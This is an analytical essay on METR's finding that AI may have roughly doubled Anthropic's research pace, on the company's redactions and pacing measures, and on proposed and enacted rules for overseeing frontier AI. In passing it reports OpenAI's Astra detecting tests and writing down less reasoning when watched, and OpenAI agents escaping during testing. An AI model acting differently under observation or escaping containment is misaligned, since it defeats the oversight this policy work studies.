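AI's share of the increase matters because the threshold concerns what a model contributes to progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the threshold. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives about 2.6 times, which is above it. These calculations are rough, and METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, whereas the policy's baseline is AI progress from 2018 to 2024.

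### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

METR published a companion document on the same day, 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, just as it had agreed with the February report's conclusion. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

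METR calculated that one indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Reasonable choices of method give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so arguing over the 1.97 figure can't settle this. That is a problem for the information view, because METR had better evidence than outsiders normally get and still couldn't place Anthropic clearly on one side of the company's own threshold. More data might narrow the range, but Anthropic's researchers had more data than METR and were also unsure.

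A rule for doubtful cases would have helped more. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter biological safeguards, it adopted them anyway. It could have treated the research threshold the same way and announced that it had crossed it once this became plausible. The policy requires so little at that point that this would have been easy to do, but it might not have slowed anything down.

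### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

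When METR considered whether progress would speed up further, it saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent more progress in the next 12 months. It said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and that it wasn't confident in its latest assessment. An outside expert might spot a bottleneck that METR missed, but can't look for one without the details. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than METR considers ideal.

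Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. That may be right, since METR said it had relied heavily on the hidden evidence. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since a detailed account of what makes its research faster could help rivals copy it and speed up the race. But the same details are valuable trade secrets, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Both reasons can be true, and outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason. The headline result may have helped the company with investors, who could read "twice as fast" as good news.

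### The reply from Anthropic

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping others go faster. "I think we made the right call," he wrote, adding that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

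McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps on safety and security. That report would have been the natural place to respond to METR about the threshold. When Amodei announced new measures on 30 November, an Associated Press story on WPXI cited METR's estimate but did not mention the report. It is unclear whether Anthropic had published it by then.

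McCandlish's agreement with METR also suggests that Anthropic's leaders learned little from the assessment, which METR had based largely on the company's own figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already warned on 12 September that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Later that month, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

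The assessment gave people outside Anthropic more information, but they could not decide what the company would train next. Mowshowitz writes that it led many to expect powerful AI sooner, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### The measures of 30 November

Amodei's second essay on pacing contained three measures that are easy to confuse, because each involves waiting for something:

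| Measure | What has to wait | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of initial training for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release hold | The general release of some newer models | Until safeguards against misuse improve |
| 14-day wait | The use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | Two weeks after training |

The pretraining delay concerns a model that didn't yet exist. Anthropic said it would use the time to improve its alignment work and better protect its weights against theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Training would begin in January, though the headline could give the impression that customers would get the model then. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it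 wasn't satisfied by January.

The release hold applies to models that Anthropic had already trained. It limits what customers can use but does not by itself stop employees from using the same models for research.

The 14-day wait restricts employees' use of a new model for some kinds of work, but they may still use it immediately for alignment, security and other safety research. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is highly critical of the company.

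### What outsiders can verify, and what the delay cost

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin. A company could therefore announce a delay it had planned anyway, perhaps because its computers or data weren't ready.

One piece of evidence against this is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", to protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under a law that protects investors, and this is the best public assurance that the delay was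 real. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something.

The prospectus contains no such support for the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which research counts as capabilities and which counts as safety, and some projects are both. For example, if an employee uses a new model to design better training exercises for alignment, the exercises might also make the next model more capable. Readers of Amodei's essay can't examine such cases, but an evaluator embedded in the company, as he has proposed, could.

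Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. According to Mathur, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. This is probably a real sacrifice, whatever one thinks of the dates, because those employees will have less time to make models more capable.

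But the delay didn't interrupt sales. Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The jump in its share price on the day of the essay is hard to interpret, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

The delay also looks smaller when compared with METR's estimate. If Anthropic really does progress at twice its old rate and all its research stopped for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it once made in 92. Its average pace for the year would fall only from 2 to about 1.8 times the old rate. The true effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working while pretraining is delayed.

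Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Because the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, he wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

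### Whether METR changed a decision

Anthropic apparently decided to delay pretraining before METR published, although news of the delay came afterward. Anthropic filed the prospectus ten days before METR published and three days before METR finished its work. If the prospectus and the essay refer to the same delay, which seems likely, the published finding can't have caused the original decision.

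METR might still have influenced the delay earlier, since its staff had been talking to Anthropic's researchers since August. But the reason given in the prospectus was the theft of weights, not the pace of research. Amodei added alignment as a reason in November, and Anthropic may have lengthened the delay in between. Only Anthropic's internal records could show whether METR contributed to that.

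The release hold is even less likely to have resulted from METR's work, because the hold is meant to prevent misuse by customers. It could also widen the gap, revealed by METR's data, between when Anthropic's staff start using a model and when outsiders can examine it. Staff were already using unreleased models to help with research.

The 14-day wait does address the process METR measured. Anthropic announced it 25 days after the assessment, so METR could have prompted the rule or helped people inside the company who supported it to persuade others. But Amodei had been worried about the same process since September and might have introduced the rule anyway.

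The wait would also have had a limited effect on the acceleration METR found. Three models finished training between July and October, so the wait would have kept the newest model out of capability research for a total of six weeks in about four months. Researchers could presumably have kept using the previous model during those weeks.

METR's finding didn't clearly warrant a stronger response. METR had judged the risk from the July models to be low, so Anthropic didn't defy it by continuing to develop AI. The warning was about where the acceleration might lead, and Anthropic's policy didn't specify how much faster research had to become before the company would stop.

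## Rules that attach a consequence to a finding

METR could report that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, but no rule required anyone to respond. Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed several kinds of rules that would require a response, and some are now law. They differ mainly in how much they let the developer decide, and the table starts with those that allow the most discretion.

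| Instrument | Who produces the finding | Who judges it | What follows | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | The developer | Anyone who reads it | Criticism, or a fine for not publishing | The developer, by rewriting its own framework |
| Evaluators with inside access | The evaluators | The evaluators | A public report | The developer, if access is voluntary |
| Safety case | The developer | Its leaders or a regulator | No training or release until the judge accepts the argument | Whoever judges it |
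| Mandatory audit | An auditor | The auditor, against a standard | A report, and usually a duty to fix problems | The regulator |
| Power to block | The developer, an evaluator or a regulator | A regulator or a court | The model stays off the market | The regulator or court |

A developer can fully comply with a duty to publish and still release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. The American state laws passed so far consist mostly of such duties.

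### Duties to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published while SB 53 was still a bill, reported that companies would have 15 days to report an incident and would share internal risk assessments with the state confidentially.

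The act requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which obliges a company to stop only if it has promised to. A company that releases a model above a certain threshold without safeguards would break the law if it had written that it wouldn't, but not if it had written only that it "may consider" a pause. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

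A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making strict promises than vague ones. Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate framework for the act has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. In his comments on Amodei's second pacing essay, Zvi worries that any developer could satisfy the law with a risk report without taking the exercise seriously.

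New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and left duties much like California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

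Disclosure rules may be useful even for companies that already publish long system cards. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported in 2025 Amodei's argument that companies might become less willing to publish as their models grew more powerful. Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins for four months, which suggests that his concern was reasonable.

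### Evaluators inside the company

Companies choose what to include in the documents they publish. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers also give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products.

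Anthropic announced in October that it had brought in six people from METR, according to Exame (2026). They have desks, equipment, and access to internal systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and some details of the models' architecture. Anthropic has no general veto over what METR publishes, but it can demand the removal of anything in confidential categories the two defined beforehand.

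These terms look better than the ones for METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which let the company redact anything that wasn't already public, though much depends on how broad the confidential categories are. Johnson reports that Anthropic has also embedded SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Zvi approves of the idea but thinks developers already fall short of full employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect.

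An embedded evaluator could check whether a company follows internal rules such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. But under these voluntary arrangements, an evaluator who finds a violation can only publish it. The company still decides how to respond, and it can legally end the arrangement.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues that its model is safe enough and backs each step with evidence. Suppose the developer wants to show that the model won't help a novice make a pathogen. It might argue that the model can't provide the help, which requires evidence that testers drew out everything the model could do. Or it might argue that the safeguards would block the help, which requires evidence that skilled attackers failed to get past the classifiers and that the developer would notice if someone succeeded. A reviewer can challenge each step separately.

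In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that governments could introduce safety cases gradually. Developers would first have to notify the government of a large training run. Later they would submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, as operators do for building and running nuclear power plants. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield also describes a similar check before release, in which the regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training if tests failed to show that a model was acceptably safe with its safeguards. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips.

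A rule requiring a convincing safety case before release would matter most when test results are inconclusive. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that testers of OpenAI's Astra found that the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and on Rodriguez's account OpenAI released it anyway. Under such a rule, the testers' answer would have been a reason to hold the model back, unless OpenAI could show that its other safeguards made the doubt unimportant.

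How demanding a safety case is depends on who judges it. Anthropic's August Risk Report already has much of the structure of a safety case, but the company's own executives approve such reports. The same document would have more influence on the release if a regulator had to accept it first. The regulator would need staff who could recognise a bad argument, and most people with that skill now work for developers or for the few organisations that evaluate them.

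### Audits without a duty to be audited

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

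Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The board committee must ensure that someone fixes the problems the auditors find, but the accord doesn't require the company to hold back a model in the meantime. It also sets no common test method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

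California has started to regulate AI auditors. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a state credential for "independent verification organizations". From January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, lets only registered auditors check an AI company's compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest likely to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at that company for the matter being audited.

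Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but one reason to do so is that an audit can reduce the developer's legal liability. The first version of SB 813 would have gone much further by giving a company civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That immunity would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Amodei, by contrast, writes in his November essay that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability.

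On 18 September, California's governor issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

Auditors need good standards as well as independence. Under AB 1405, an auditor's written procedure must refer to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk management standards were mostly written for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models. An honest auditor could apply such a standard correctly and still learn little about whether a frontier model is dangerous.

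In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal framework that would make audits compulsory. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. This part of the proposal is closest to the reform in Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully after factories could no longer choose them.

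### The power to block

The European Union has the broadest of these powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers improvements, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

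Article 101 backs these requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A fine of that size could substantially change a developer's cut-off *C*/*L* in the decision model. But the Act doesn't require developers to get approval before release, so the Commission may have to find and act on a problem while people are already using the model.

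The US government has no comparable safety law, though it has blocked access to models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Officials can act quickly, but they used export rules, which give little guidance on what evidence should justify stopping a model or allowing it back.

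In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a purpose-built regulatory system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It would require outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

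Anthropic's draft bill, which reporters obtained in October, sets a higher bar. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the process would have several steps:

1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, it has 72 hours to tell the department.
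3. The department may ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.
4. The judge may order the suspension if the risk is foreseeable and imminent, and threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

No other federal official could suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports.

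This process might work in an emergency, but it wouldn't help with most of the findings developers have faced. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that its model gave dangerous help with biology, or METR found that research had probably doubled in speed, nobody could have shown that a disaster was imminent. The government would have to prove danger, so an unclear result would favour release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous models. Zvi thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

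In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for much more than the draft contained. WPXI reports that he wants the government to block both training and deployment when a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of state rules.

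| Rule or proposal | Publish or report | Outside check | Duty or power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, risk summaries, incidents | None required | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | None required | None beyond the developer's framework |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for audit reports | Voluntary for developers | None |
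| White House accord | Reports to a board committee | An auditor, as a voluntary promise | None |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and serious incidents | The Commission may evaluate | The Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Framework, model reports, incidents | Registered evaluators | A judge may suspend |
| Amodei's November principles | Risk assessments and incidents | Compulsory tests and embedded evaluators | Blocks on training or release |

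### A waiting period between models

Amodei's November essay also proposes what he calls a speed limit. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the idea, reports that he compares it to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction so that people can keep it under control.

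The basic wait applies to every new frontier model, whatever the tests show. It could still lead to better findings. A company that has to wait anyway gives up nothing by testing thoroughly in the meantime, so testers face less pressure from a launch date or a research deadline.

How much a 90-day wait would slow AI development depends on how much a company needs its newest model. If each model takes three months to build and is essential for building the next, the wait would roughly double the time between models. If the previous model is almost as useful, researchers could keep using it and lose little.

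Amodei also wants developers to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and training, so a rule about releases wouldn't have covered those escapes. Johnson reports that Amodei would accept limits on the computing power used for AI research but prefers blocks on training, because companies could end a block by making their technology safer. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a block was warranted.

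Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A regulator would first have to measure that difference. METR and Anthropic couldn't agree whether one company's research had doubled in speed, and comparing a model's general intelligence with a person's is probably harder.

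In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe an older scheme that ties a pause more directly to a result. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some research. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work. The developers resume only after someone has analysed the danger and put precautions in place. A company that reports a bad result would lose less under this scheme because its rivals would have to stop too. But competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some coordination would need the government's support.

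### Capture, mistakes and foreign rivals

*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its regulation to benefit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. He expects established companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep everyone else out.

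Legal costs are unlikely to be the main barrier for a start-up that wants to train a frontier model, because training already costs a great deal and Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of the total. Anthropic's draft bill suggests a more likely form of capture, in which a developer helps to write rules that are too weak. The draft would make it hard to stop Anthropic's own models and would remove some of the state rules that now apply to them. Albergotti may be right that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers they describe, but people can also sincerely favour rules that suit them.

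Regulators can also make mistakes, and an agency that wrongly extended a 90-day wait could wipe out a company's lead. Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could halt it. This isn't quite fair to Amodei's earlier proposal, which limits the blocking power to four kinds of risk and calls for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The draft bill would add a judge. But each protection gives someone another chance to let a dangerous model through, and a judge might have only days to weigh evidence that experts interpret differently.

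The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Under a national law, an American developer loses less ground by waiting because its American rivals have to wait too, but the law doesn't hold back companies in China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposals an attempt to curb China's AI development.

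Both sides would have to be able to verify an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect, but allowed underground tests because they could be hidden. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could enforce a limit on the speed of AI development in the US, but enforcing one in both countries would require each to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable companies.

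### Penalties that discourage testing

As in the decision model, a rule that punishes bad results can give developers a reason not to look for them. This is not a large problem under current American laws, which attach few consequences to results, but several of the proposals could make it one. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, an evaluator who reports an imminent risk may lead a court to suspend the model of the client paying for the evaluation. The client would then have reason to hire a less thorough evaluator or to share as little information as it could.

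Compulsory tests would help, especially if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluator. Lawmakers can also punish developers for concealing bad results instead of for finding them. Anthropic's June framework includes civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, neither of which penalizes a developer for honestly reporting a bad result. US aviation regulators have long gone further by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA.

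Safety cases reduce the problem in a different way, because a developer that hasn't tested its model has no evidence for its argument and can't go ahead. Developers still have a reason to choose easy tests, so the regulator would need the power to name some of the tests itself or to have someone repeat them.

### Whether tests or rules should come first

Amodei used to think that detailed rules should wait. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks of AI would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported disclosure laws first, hoping legislators could use the resulting evidence to decide what to regulate. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for compulsory tests, but he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

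Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had warned about this kind of delay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that governments that demand strong evidence before acting will tend to neglect risks that are difficult to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to put off regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to register models, report incidents and submit to independent risk assessments.

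The comparison with tobacco is good evidence that an industry may ask for more research in bad faith. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because scientists in the 1960s could point to large numbers of smokers with lung cancer, while the worst harms from AI are still forecasts. But the recommended rules don't require anyone to settle those forecasts first. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, similarly argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. They want governments to encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

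In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) also argues against waiting, because he thinks research could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He would have companies adopt rough commitments early and improve them as they learn, much as they release an unfinished product and fix it later. Governments would encourage frequent revision instead of choosing between detailed regulation and doing nothing. But revision can also remove protections. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, in a rewrite that Karnofsky advocated.

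Supporters of evaluation want usable tests first because a law is easier to write once those tests exist. Without them, a legislature can create a broad agency and leave it to work out the technical details, but this takes more political support, and the agency may get stuck in procedure.

That argument is persuasive if the law includes the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that an OpenAI proposal for federal regulation specifies the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds, or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress passed the detailed parts and left the rest for later, developers would be free of state rules immediately, while the tests meant to replace those rules might take years.

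Whether better tests should come before a rule also depends on the rule. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and access for evaluators don't need mature tests and would help people develop better ones, but an automatic halt at a fixed score does need a mature test. A regulator could require safety cases somewhat earlier than an automatic halt, since the developer would have to find the evidence, but the regulator would have to decide what to do if nobody could produce a convincing case. It could start by limiting releases or requiring short delays, which do less damage if the regulator is wrong.
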